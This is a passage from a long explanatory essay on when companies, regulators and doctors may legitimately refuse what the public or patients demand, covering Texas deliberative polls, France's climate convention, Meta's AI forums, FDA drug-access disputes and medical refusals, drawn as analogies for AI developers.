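Before the meetings, more than half of the Texas customers wanted their electricity company to pursue renewable energy before anything else. Afterwards, that share had fallen in many of the polls, sometimes dramatically, while the share who put efficiency first had risen in every one. Lehr and colleagues, who watched more than 100 of the small groups, think customers had realised that renewable energy couldn't meet all their needs and that saving energy was cheap. The things customers valued, such as having enough electricity, changed much less than their choice of how to get them. That is roughly what one would expect if people had learned something. If persuasive speakers had changed their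 minds, the results should have varied with the speakers, and Lehr and colleagues found that they didn't.

Customers still wanted more renewable energy than they were getting. In Houston, the share who said the company should use more of it rose from 51% to 76%, according to the environmental group EDF.

Neither the companies nor the commission had expected this. The companies began to include renewable energy in their plans, mostly spreading the cost across all customers, and several also let customers choose to pay extra for it. The Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013) credits the polls with winning over Pat Wood, who chaired the commission. In 1999 the legislature required commercial electricity retailers to get about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. Companies had built more than 1,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity by 2003. The polls were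 only one cause. The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* also mentions better technology, cheaper equipment, and ranchers who saw they could make money from wind.

No company had promised to do what its customers said, but each had to file the results with the commission. A company that refused would have had to defend its decision to commissioners who could reject its plans and who had often heard the customers in person.

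### The French convention and "without filter"

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate was a citizens' assembly, a body of people drawn by lot who study an issue over weeks or months and make recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron commissioned it in 2019 after the Yellow Vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) describes seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. The 150 members had to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030, in what the organiser, CESE, calls a spirit of social justice.

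Unlike the Texans, who answered questions that others had written, the French members wrote their own proposals, with help from lawyers and technical experts. In January 2020 Macron told them that he would submit the proposals "without filter" to a referendum, a vote in parliament or direct regulation, according to CDURABLE.info's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020). The members gave him 149 proposals that June.

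President Macron rejected three of the 149 proposals from France's Citizens' Convention for Climate almost at once, calling them his "jokers". One would have amended the constitution to put the environment above other values, another would have taxed dividends at 4%, and the third would have lowered the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h. He promised to forward the other 146.

Many of these proposals were weakened. Members wanted to make ecocide, or severe damage to the environment, a crime, but the government made it a lesser offence. They also wanted to end domestic flights wherever a suitable low-carbon journey took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours. *Citizen's panel slams French government response to reducing emissions* (2021) reports that in February 2021 members gave the government's response on cutting emissions an average of 2.5 out of 10. They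 gave its version of ecocide 2.7, according to Natura Sciences, a French news site. A source at the ecology ministry told reporters that the marks were no surprise and that the government had been open about disagreeing on ecocide.

In *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found that the government had implemented 20% of the convention's recommendations and another 51% in a modified form.

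An elected president and parliament have a much better claim to overrule 150 people than any company has, but the refusals still looked illegitimate, mainly because of Macron's promise. If he had promised only to consider the proposals, adopting 71% of them in some form would look like a success. Members took "without filter" to mean that nobody would reword or adapt their proposals. A French president can't make parliament pass a bill unchanged, and Courant calls the episode a warning about a state that makes a promise it cannot keep. On Ovadya and colleagues' scale for AI companies, Macron had talked as though the members' decisions would take effect unless vetoed, but his government then treated most of them as advice.

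The way the government refused made matters worse. Macron's three jokers annoyed people, but everyone could see what he had rejected and argue with him about it. The later changes came while ministries were drafting the bill, and it was much harder to tell who had refused what, or why. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favoured proposals built on incentives over those built on regulation. It also did more with proposals that members had worked out in detail, a preference that is easier to defend. Some of the convention's proposals were new to the political debate, so it did more than supply ideas the government already liked.

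The members were judging what had happened to their own work, so their marks aren't neutral. The public also appeared united partly because of how the convention worked. *Deliberating on climate action* (2021), a report by researchers who observed the debates, describes a strong emphasis on consensus that left little room for dissent. Giraudet (2022) recommends firmer rules for how a government must follow up an assembly's proposals. At a minimum, the government would say beforehand who will decide on each proposal and by when, and would give reasons for every rejection.

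Local governments are also selective about which public proposals they adopt. In *Cherry-picking Participation* (2018), Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities. Authorities were less likely to adopt a proposal if it was expensive, challenged existing policy or lacked support inside the administration. Expense is a reasonable ground for refusal, but a conflict with existing policy is a poor one on its own, since a council doesn't need to consult people to keep its policies as they are. Residents can't tell which reason led to a refusal unless the council explains it.

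### Stanford's forums on AI

Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford has run forums with Meta, the owner of Facebook, since 2022. They are deliberative polls held by video, with software that manages the queue of speakers and prompts quiet people to talk. The forums on AI listed by Meta are these:

| Date | Companies | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Meta | How chatbots should treat users | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US |
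| October 2024 | Meta | AI agents, which act on a user's behalf | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
| November 2025 | Meta and five others | AI agents | 503 in India and the US |
| November 2025 | Meta | Wearable AI, such as smart glasses | 550 in India and the US |

The 2023 forum asked whether people may have romantic relationships with chatbots, a question developers have since had to decide. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that after deliberating, more than 70% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to keep to friendly companionship. In the US, the share rose from 67.6% to 72.8%. Most of that rise probably came from people who had been undecided, because opposition stayed at about 13% and the average rating hardly changed.

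Participants also rated a proposal to let users interact with chatbots in any way they liked within the law. In Brazil, 63.7% supported it after deliberating and 78.2% supported the proposal to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, so at least 41.9% must have supported both. Only 37.7% of Brazilians favoured a similar proposal that mentioned romance and added that users would be informed. After a weekend of discussion, participants evidently still held some contradictory views and were still influenced by how a question was worded. A developer could have cited whichever result supported what it already wanted to do.

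The samples were not quite random either. The polling firm interviewed more than 16,000 people from its own panels, and about 9% of them took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but weighting can't fully correct for any difference in views between people who are willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots and people who aren't.

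The newest detailed results come from the forum on wearables. In its report on the 319 American participants, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that opposition to glasses that watch all the time and decide for themselves what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. The participants also rated several answers to the question of who should decide how people use AI glasses in public:

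| Who should decide | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| People themselves, following social norms | 59.2% | 67.9% |
| Governments | 31.6% | 38.9% |
| Companies | 22.7% | 23.9% |
| The AI assistant on the glasses | 21.5% | 19.6% |
| Nobody (no rules) | 35.8% | 24.3% |

Only the ratings for having no rules changed by a statistically significant amount, and some of the other movement came from people who had first answered "don't know". Still, after hearing the arguments, fewer than a quarter wanted companies to make the rules. The question was about how people may use the glasses, so this result doesn't show that participants thought companies must build whatever people ask for. A company that declines to sell glasses that record constantly would be doing what most participants wanted.

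The other forum that November involved Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked the idea of agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Ordinary polls often offer only a yes or a no, but people who have time to discuss a product often ask for it with conditions. A developer that refuses the product entirely may then be refusing more than it needs to.

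The share of people who said that AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after the forum in all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025 for which the laboratory reports figures. The American share rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in 2023 and from 38.2% to 47.2% in 2025. Perhaps people had learned what AI was good for, but a company that sells AI had helped to organise the events, and a fifth of the Americans in the wearables forum agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence their group. Not everyone left well informed, as only 13.4% could say afterwards what kind of data language models use.

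None of the companies appears to have bound itself to the results. Meta says the forums "inform" its products and policies. Its clearest example is mute assist, a speech-detection tool added to its virtual worlds after a 2022 forum on harassment there. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", while the company was still working out how to use such input. Meta also chose the countries for the 2023 forum. This puts the forums just above the bottom of the scale that Ovadya and colleagues describe, at the level where participants inform the company and the company decides. Most other developers have gone no further. According to *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also commissioned deliberative projects by 2024. OpenAI later ran a public survey that involved no deliberation.

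Stanford publishes the results, so a company that ignores them can't easily pretend that people asked for something else. But Alice Siu, who helps run the forums, wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and asked policymakers to create incentives for public deliberation.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly, independent of developers and national governments, on how fast the most powerful AI should advance. They argue that developers and governments might slow down if each could trust the others to do the same. Evaluators whom the developers engage, and who apply the developers' own risk thresholds, can't give rivals that assurance. An assembly might be more credible, but it would have to speak for billions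 of people who took no part in it.

### The people who weren't in the room

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving randomly selected groups that deliberate authority over everyone else. Before they deliberate, the members think much as the public does. Afterwards they know more and many have changed their minds, as intended, so they no longer think as the public does. Everyone else still has the old opinions and hasn't heard the reasons for the new ones, so asking them to accept the result is asking for what Lafont calls blind deference. They also can't assume that deliberating would have led them to agree with the result, because participants usually still disagree at the end and someone who didn't take part doesn't know which side she would have joined.

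Defenders of deliberative polls can argue that if 85% of a representative group ends up wanting to control when their glasses record, someone who wasn't in the group would probably have wanted that too. But people know things about themselves that change the odds. In Texas, customers with lower incomes were more likely to say that only volunteers should pay for renewable energy, so a poor customer who stayed at home had reason to doubt that she would have agreed with the majority at the meeting.

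When opponents challenged a plan by one of the Texas companies to add 25 to 50 cents a month to every customer's bill for a new wind farm, the company produced a survey of the people who had attended its meeting more than a year before. They still approved, and some thought the company might do more. This is good evidence that their opinions had lasted. But nearly all the customers who would pay had never been to the meeting and weren't surveyed.

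People do defer to others who have heard evidence they haven't, as when they accept the verdicts of juries and the votes of legislators. Lafont can reply that a jury decides one case under laws that others made, and that voters can remove a legislator but not the members of a random sample.

Lafont's objection doesn't help a developer that wants to overrule the sample, though, because everyone else would then have to defer to the developer's executives, who weren't chosen by lot and whose discussions were private. Lafont thinks deliberating groups are useful for challenging majority opinion and starting a wider debate. A developer could use a forum this way by publishing the participants' reasons and its own reasons for disagreeing, then giving other people time to respond before it decides.

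### The case against democratizing AI

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, doubts that more public participation is the right aim. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), he argues that the call for it rests on weak grounds because it answers no real demand for legitimacy. He also argues that more participation duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that cause injustice, is morally short-sighted, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it.

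His point about legitimacy is convincing for a company with many competitors, but much less so for the only supplier of something people badly need. The charge that deliberation duplicates the work of legislatures, courts and regulators also depends on the case, since many of them have no rules about how affectionate a chatbot may be. Deliberation can also serve these institutions directly. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll Stanford held in October 2025 with 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado on proposals in Colorado's AI law.

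Cost is a difficulty. The French convention cost about €6.7 million, or nearly €45,000 per member. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, ran an American assembly on high-risk AI with 40 people over eight days. In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (2024), Zhang responds that meeting by video saves money and lets people who couldn't travel take part.

A more radical saving would be to have AI agents deliberate on behalf of individual people, which Prabhu (2026) tested in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Such agents could also discuss information that a company can't show the public, which would be useful when the dispute is about an unreleased model. Most of the 746 participants preferred to take part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, between giving views to a single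 AI model and taking part directly. But agents had more influence when their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative, so people who knew how to write such instructions could gain an advantage.

The wearables forum gives some support to Himmelreich's charge of moral short-sightedness. Participants recognised that glasses which constantly interpret their surroundings could help people with disabilities, who would otherwise have to keep granting permission. Yet nearly three quarters opposed the general proposal for such glasses. A company that counted only that vote would withhold the feature from the people who need it most. To learn that participants saw a case for an exception, it would also have to read their discussions.

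Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Many assembly participants might agree with him. Most of those in Zhang's wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to determine who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. In Texas, a public regulator had already combined the two approaches by making the companies consult their customers, hearing the answers and keeping the power to decide.

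## Patients who demanded unproven drugs

People with a fatal illness who ask for an untested drug have far more at stake than the Texas customers, who were deciding about a few dollars on a monthly bill. In the United States, these patients usually need permission from a public regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug has had to give the FDA "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. Patients have campaigned for half a century against this rule or the way the FDA applies it. Some of them were badly wrong, but others understood the problem better than the officials did.

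### Laetrile

Laetrile is a name for amygdalin and similar substances, which come mainly from apricot kernels and almonds and can release cyanide. *Unproven methods of cancer management* traces its use against cancer to Ernst Krebs Sr., who proposed in the 1920s that amygdalin killed cancer cells. The theory didn't fit the biochemistry, and his son revised it at least twice. In one version laetrile was a vitamin, B17, and people got cancer because they lacked it. In animal tests in the 1970s, laetrile did not kill tumours.

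The campaign grew anyway. Groups such as the Committee for Freedom of Choice in Cancer Therapy argued that dying adults should be free to take what they liked, and many state legislators agreed. By 1979, 17 states had legalised laetrile for cancer patients, while similar bills had failed in 14 others. By early 1982, 27 states had legalised it, according to NZPA's *Laetrile ‘not effective’ as cancer cure*. Elected legislators in more than half the states had sided with patients against an unelected agency. But the agency was applying a law passed by Congress, and shipping the drug across state lines was still a federal offence.

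Cancer patients and their spouses had sued in 1975 to end that ban. An appeals court ruled in their favour, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" mean nothing for people who will die whatever anyone does. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The justices said a drug can be effective without curing anybody if it prolongs life or reduces pain as its seller claims. A drug is unsafe for anyone, dying or not, if the possible benefit doesn't make up for the danger. People can also die because they take a harmless drug instead of something that would have helped.

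The justices also relied on doctors' testimony that nobody can reliably tell in advance which patients are terminal. Some critically ill people recover, so an exemption for the dying would also have covered people who were not dying. The FDA would also have lost its power to keep any drug, not only laetrile, from terminal patients. Earlier sellers had offered cancer patients coloured floodlamps and pastes made with Limburger cheese.

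The argument about who is terminal is the most persuasive of these because it starts from the campaigners' own premises. It is weaker for a patient who has tried every accepted treatment and knows the odds. The justices decided what Congress had meant, left the constitutional question to the lower courts, and said that any exemption was for legislators to create, so they didn't settle whether such a patient ought to have one.

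Patients' own reports about laetrile could mislead. Chemotherapy often makes people feel terrible, so someone who gives it up for laetrile may feel better for a while and credit the laetrile.

The National Cancer Institute then paid for a proper trial, reported in *A Clinical Trial of Amygdalin (Laetrile) in the Treatment of Human Cancer* (Moertel, Fleming and colleagues, 1982). The researchers gave 178 patients the drug with the diet, enzymes and vitamins that its promoters recommended. Most patients were in good general condition, and a third had never had chemotherapy, so the researchers had not chosen hopeless cases. According to CAM-Cancer, which reviews evidence on alternative cancer treatments, most patients received daily injections of 4.5 grams per square metre of body surface for 21 days, then took half-gram tablets three times a day, while a smaller group got more.

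Of the 175 patients whose results the researchers could assess, one had a tumour shrink enough to count as a response, and that patient's cancer later grew again. Within seven months the disease had progressed in all 175. Several had symptoms of cyanide poisoning or blood cyanide levels approaching the lethal range. Two of the six patients in an earlier pilot study had also shown symptoms of cyanide poisoning while taking the tablets.

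The trial had no control group, so it couldn't rule out that laetrile lengthened life by a week or two. But cancers rarely shrink by themselves, so the trial could still show whether laetrile shrank them, and the promoters had claimed far more than an extra week or two of life. Burke asked Bristol's voters to judge him by the opinions they would hold in five years. The FDA's commissioner formally ruled against laetrile in July 1977, and his ruling met that standard about four and a half years later because researchers had tested the drug, which neither a refusal nor 27 state laws could do.

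### AIDS activists and the FDA

In 1986 researchers stopped the first large trial of AZT, a drug against HIV, because 19 patients on the placebo had died and only one on the drug had. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987. But many patients couldn't tolerate it, and The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* put its cost at up to $800 a month. People who wanted a different drug could try to join a trial, apply to one of the few access programmes the FDA monitored, or buy on the underground market.

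On 11 October 1988, about 1,500 activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. ACT UP, which organized the protest, had given them a handbook of more than forty pages on drug law and approval procedures. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) quotes the group's position: "We are simply asking the FDA to do it quicker." In 1989, ACT UP member Jim Eigo told a federal committee that the activists didn't want unsafe drugs to kill them or their friends, and that they disagreed with people who would abolish the requirement that drugs work.

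The patients' best arguments were about trial design. Researchers often compared a new drug with a placebo, barred participants from other treatments, and waited to see who died or got worse. In *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989), ACT UP argued that this was unreliable as well as cruel. Participants secretly took other drugs, which blurred the comparison, so researchers had to enroll more people and the results came later. ACT UP wanted researchers to compare new drugs with existing treatments, or with each other where no treatment existed. It also wanted them to allow medicines that prevent infections, measure outcomes that appear well before death, and admit women, drug users and people who couldn't tolerate AZT. Only about 7,000 Americans had joined an AIDS trial, which ACT UP estimated was less than 0.5% of those infected.

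The activists were partly mistaken. Two useless drugs will look equally good if researchers compare them only with each other, and a placebo is often the quickest way to find out whether a drug works. But the activists were right that a trial produces bad data if its participants have strong reasons to break the rules. Anthony Fauci, who ran the federal institute responsible for AIDS research, conceded the general point in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*. He said the old approach worked well for other diseases but was "ill-suited" to HIV, "and the activists knew it."

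Scholars disagree about why officials gave way. According to *Virtual diversity*, the sociologist Steven Epstein argued in *Impure Science* (1996) that political activism was crucial. *Virtual diversity* accepts that protest may have got the activists a hearing, but argues that they would have failed if they hadn't learned enough science to propose workable trials. The two explanations are compatible, since officials could have ignored a good proposal from people who had no way to embarrass them.

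*Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* recounts that the FDA set up formal routes to experimental drugs outside trials in 1987 and a faster path to approval for some drugs in 1988. A later policy, parallel track, let people with HIV take a drug while trials of it continued. According to *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency*, patients qualified only if they couldn't join a trial, early safety results were available, and doctors could monitor side effects. Turning away people who could join a trial served future patients, who needed the trial's results, so this refusal was partly to prevent harm to third parties.

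Accelerated approval followed in 1992. It lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate, a measurement used in place of an outcome patients care about, such as living longer. The company is then supposed to run further studies to confirm the benefit. For HIV, the usual surrogate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys.

Research on AZT soon showed that a surrogate could be badly misleading. An American trial had found in 1989 that AZT delayed illness in people with HIV who had no symptoms yet, and many doctors began to prescribe it early. The Concorde trial followed 1,749 such people in Britain, Ireland and France for about three years. Half were assigned to start AZT at once and half to wait until they became ill, though some of the second group started sooner because their CD4 counts had fallen. The early starters had higher CD4 counts,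 but 92% of them were alive after three years, compared with 94% of those who waited, a difference that could easily be chance. About the same share of each group had developed AIDS or died.

When the first Concorde results appeared in 1993, patients who had taken AZT early had put up with its side effects for years and apparently lived no longer than those who had waited. Concorde didn't show that AZT was useless for people who were already ill, or that early treatment was a bad idea in principle. In 2015 another large trial, START, found that starting early with modern combinations of drugs prevents serious illness.

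By then some activists had doubts about what they had won. Mark Harrington, who had moved from ACT UP to the Treatment Action Group (TAG), had represented patients on an FDA advisory committee in April 1992, when it considered Roche's drug ddC. Harrington (2001) recalls seeing no evidence that it was safe and effective. The night before the vote, activists debated it at length in a hotel room, and he decided that he should vote for approval because his role was to represent them. This was close to what Cruger had promised the voters of Bristol. Harrington voted to approve ddC for use with AZT but not alone, and he came to regret it. Roche never produced the evidence it was supposed to gather after approval.

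When Roche prepared to seek accelerated approval for another drug, saquinavir, TAG and several allies asked the FDA to hold off. Their *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) proposed a large, simple trial that would compare two doses with a placebo while letting participants take whatever older drugs they chose. POZ's *Protease Inhibited* puts the trial's planned size at 18,000 people. The activists wrote that patients needed to know what a drug did before they staked their lives on it, and that if the FDA approved saquinavir too soon, researchers would have to test later drugs against one whose benefit nobody had measured.

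Many other activists were appalled, and Harrington later admitted that TAG should have consulted more widely first. The FDA approved saquinavir in late 1995, and much stronger drugs of the same type arrived within months. Harrington believes the delay spared thousands of people from taking a weak drug, becoming resistant, and then getting no benefit from the stronger ones. He is defending his own campaign, and someone who died in the summer of 1995 might have preferred the weak drug. Still, the people who had fought hardest for early access changed their demands after looking at the results.

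### A right to try

Abigail Burroughs, a young woman with cancer, couldn't get an experimental drug she sought and died in 2001. The FDA approved it years later (The Washington Times, 2007). Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which asked the FDA to let companies sell drugs to terminally ill patients after Phase I, the first round of human tests, usually on 20 to 80 people. The FDA replied that this would give "almost total weight to the goal of early availability". It never answered the group's later formal petition.

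The Alliance sued and lost in the district court in 2004. It won before a divided panel of appeals judges in 2006, but the full appeals court then ruled against it by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). The majority held that the US Constitution protects an unwritten right only if it is deeply rooted in the country's history, and that governments had regulated dangerous drugs since colonial times. The judges also distinguished a patient's right to refuse treatment, which courts had long protected, from a right to obtain a particular drug. Passing Phase I shows only that a drug is safe enough for more testing under close supervision, not for sale. Only about 5% of cancer drugs that enter human trials are eventually approved.

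Judge Judith Rogers, in dissent, thought the majority had misdescribed the right at stake. She saw it as a person's right to try to save her own life, which she said the common law had long respected in its rules on self-defence and rescue. Doctors may already prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has never assessed, and in one study they did so about 21% of the time. Rogers thought the FDA could refuse, but only if it proved a compelling reason. She called it "a dangerous brand of paternalism" to deny a dying patient her only chance without such proof.

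A patient who is otherwise certain to die may find even a 5% chance worth taking. But 5% is the chance that a drug will be approved, not that it will cure her, and many approved cancer drugs extend life by only months. If she takes an unproven drug, she may also lose some of the time she has left to its side effects.

The majority told the Alliance to take its case to Congress, and in 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act. The law covers patients with a life-threatening disease who have run out of approved options and can't join a trial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, the drug must have completed Phase I and still be in active development. When these conditions are met, patients don't need the FDA's permission.

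Few drugs have reached patients under the Right to Try law. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The law doesn't require the FDA to publish how many patients took them. President Trump has repeatedly said the law saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this, according to *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026).

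The FDA was seldom the obstacle. Under its older programme, expanded access, it approved 17,806 of 17,964 requests for single patients between 2019 and 2023, or 99%. That rate overstates patients' access a little, because it excludes those whose drug company refused and who therefore had nothing to send the FDA. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely to refuse than the agency. Neither expanded access nor the Right to Try Act obliges a company to supply a drug, and a company that hopes to win approval has little reason to go around the FDA. The Act therefore let patients bypass the FDA, whose refusals they could challenge in public, but it left companies free to refuse them without such a challenge. A supporter of the law, writing in the Cato Institute's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can’t They Use It?*, describes its record as "far thinner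 than the rhetoric".

The idea is still spreading. PBS's *Trump signs order to speed review of psychedelics* reported that in April 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a Right to Try route for psychedelic drugs, including ibogaine, which has support among combat veterans but carries serious safety risks. BioCentury's *Trump’s psychedelic order tests review norms* (2026) suggests that the order may matter most as a precedent for political intervention in drug regulation.

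### Aducanumab

The FDA also approved aducanumab against its advisers' recommendation. Biogen developed the drug, sold as Aduhelm, to treat Alzheimer's disease by clearing amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. After analysing more data, it announced that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo. Patients in the other, nearly identical trial had not benefited.

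The Alzheimer's Association, a large patient charity, urged the FDA to approve the drug, and patients and relatives pleaded for it at a public hearing in November 2020. They had waited since 2003 for a new Alzheimer's drug, and some said that even a few more good months would matter. But ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted against treating the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

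In June 2021 the FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow Alzheimer's disease. It hadn't asked its advisory committee about using that route, and three members resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and later halved it. In trials, about 40% of patients on the high dose had developed swelling or small bleeds in the brain, though most of these caused no symptoms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, refused to pay except for patients in approved trials, and few people ever took the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. The company said it wanted to use the money elsewhere and had found no new problem with the drug.

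Defenders of the approval can point to lecanemab, a similar drug that slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in a later trial. We know amyloid was a reasonable target because researchers finished that trial. Nobody finished the confirmatory trial of aducanumab, so the patients who took it never found out whether it had helped them. It is also unclear how much patients' pleas influenced the FDA. Congressional investigators concentrated on how closely the agency's staff had worked with Biogen, and a company that stands to make billions can easily use patients' sincere demand for its product to obscure its own interest.

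### Why the FDA's refusals carried weight

The laetrile campaigners were as sincere as the AIDS activists, and often as desperate, but they wanted an exemption from testing, which would have left later patients knowing no more than earlier ones. ACT UP wanted better tests, with access through a "parallel track" for people who couldn't take part in them, and it asked for data on side effects from everyone on that track. The Right to Try Act, by contrast, limits how the FDA may use the results of treatments given under it.

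A regulator or company facing such a demand could ask the people making it what evidence would change their minds. *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir* (Harrington, 1995) lists TAG's conditions for supporting early approval of drugs like saquinavir, including trials already under way that could show whether patients stayed well or lived longer, and a programme to give people the drug in the meantime. It is much harder to think of a result that would have convinced the laetrile movement that its drug didn't work.

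Patients could also challenge the FDA's refusals through Congress, which had given the agency the job of judging drugs and could change the rules, as it did in 2018. In Estlund's terms, the agency could explain what made it boss without claiming to know best. Its standard of evidence was public and applied to everyone, so researchers could test laetrile against it and TAG could cite it against a drug company. When the FDA approved aducanumab, outsiders could see where it had departed from its advisers' view.

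Appeals mattered even when patients lost them. In December 2006, while the Abigail Alliance's case was still before the court, the FDA proposed new rules to widen access to experimental drugs. ACT UP had asked for voting seats on the committees that made the decisions, and activists persuaded federal agencies to include patient representatives, which is how Harrington came to vote on ddC. By contrast, the FDA failed when it never answered the petition, because people had no response to argue against.

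The FDA's judgement may still be unreliable, because its officials have a reason to refuse too often. An official who approves a drug that kills people will have to explain it to Congress, while people who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it would have saved them. AIDS activists were right to draw attention to those deaths. A doctor who refuses to give a treatment, or a developer that withholds a model, may have the same bias. But a developer usually writes its own standard and can change it without asking anyone, and a disappointed user has no court to appeal to.

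Drug companies are closer to AI developers in this respect, and at least one has tried to make its refusals less arbitrary. In 2015 Johnson & Johnson set up a panel under Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, to help develop a policy on access to its experimental drugs. The company also kept requiring FDA review, because the agency may know of safety data that the company doesn't.

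## Doctors who decline a treatment the patient wants

Even after the FDA approves a drug, patients usually need a doctor to prescribe it, and the doctor can refuse. Most people accept this, even though doctors are unelected and may earn more by prescribing the drug.

### A right to refuse but not to demand

A competent patient, one who can understand and weigh the decision, may refuse almost any treatment. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, tells them in *Personal beliefs and medical practice* to respect such a decision even if they think it "wrong or irrational". For example, a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion even if she could die without it. Her doctor may advise her but must not pressure her.

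The same patient can't insist on a treatment. Under the GMC's *Decision making and consent*, a doctor who doubts that a treatment is in her clinical interests should first ask why she wants it and what she expects from it. If he still thinks it wouldn't serve her needs, he should not provide it. The American Medical Association, whose code of ethics is not law, takes much the same view. Its *Medically ineffective interventions* states that respecting patients' autonomy doesn't mean giving them treatments "simply because they (or their surrogates) request them."

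A patient who refuses an operation is asking the doctor to leave her body alone, but one who demands an operation needs somebody else to perform it and take responsibility for the result. The judges in the Abigail Alliance case relied on a similar distinction. It applies easily to AI, since anyone may stop using a chatbot without giving a reason, but someone who demands a particular chatbot needs a company to run it.

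Doctors have limited room to refuse a treatment as futile. The American Medical Association warns them that "futile" has no universal definition, because it depends on the patient's values and goals. If a treatment would give a dying man two more uncomfortable weeks, it is pointless if he mainly wants comfort, but not if he wants to see his daughter get married next Saturday. His doctor knows better than he does whether the treatment would extend his life, but not whether the extra time would be worth the discomfort.

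### Professional and conscientious refusals

A doctor makes a professional refusal when a treatment doesn't meet the standard of care, which is roughly what competent doctors would accept as proper treatment. For example, a doctor might refuse to prescribe antibiotics for a cold. A doctor makes a conscientious refusal when providing a treatment conflicts with her own values, even if the treatment is medically sound, as when she won't prescribe contraception because of her religion.

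The AMA expects doctors who refuse a treatment on professional grounds to discuss the patient's goals, clear up misunderstandings, promise that appropriate care will continue, and try to agree on another plan. If the patient keeps asking, the doctor should bring in an ethics committee or something similar and respect the patient's right to appeal. If that doesn't settle the matter, the doctor should look for another doctor or hospital willing to provide the treatment. But a doctor who can't arrange a transfer has no ethical obligation to provide it.

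The AMA also gives doctors "considerable latitude" to follow their consciences, though not in emergencies. Before taking on a patient, they should explain what they won't provide. They should also describe every relevant option, including the one they object to, and generally refer the patient to someone who will provide it. The GMC lets doctors refuse to prescribe contraception altogether, but doesn't let them prescribe it only to married women. The doctor must not imply any judgement of the patient or leave her "with nowhere to turn". If it isn't practical for her to arrange to see someone else, the doctor must make sure somebody arranges it for her. This guidance dates from 2013, and the GMC is reviewing responses to a draft replacement, according to its consultation page, *Personal beliefs and medical practice* (2026).

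The lack of an alternative matters much more when a doctor refuses an effective treatment for reasons of conscience. The AMA considers that doctor's obligation to the patient stronger if no other doctor is available to provide the treatment. When a doctor refuses a treatment because it doesn't work, and no other doctor will provide it either, the first doctor was probably right to refuse.

A developer that is the only source of a product should therefore make clear why it is refusing to supply it. Being the only supplier doesn't oblige it to provide a product that it has good evidence would injure users, but it does count heavily against refusing one that its staff merely disapprove of. Companies will be tempted to call a product unsafe when they mean it is distasteful. Doctors may be tempted too, but their patients can check what they say against published medical guidelines.

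### What happens when patients expect antibiotics

Most coughs and sore throats come from viruses or clear up by themselves, so antibiotics usually do little for them. Needless prescriptions also help bacteria become resistant, which harms other people. A doctor who refuses to prescribe them therefore protects both the patient and others, but many doctors give in when patients ask.

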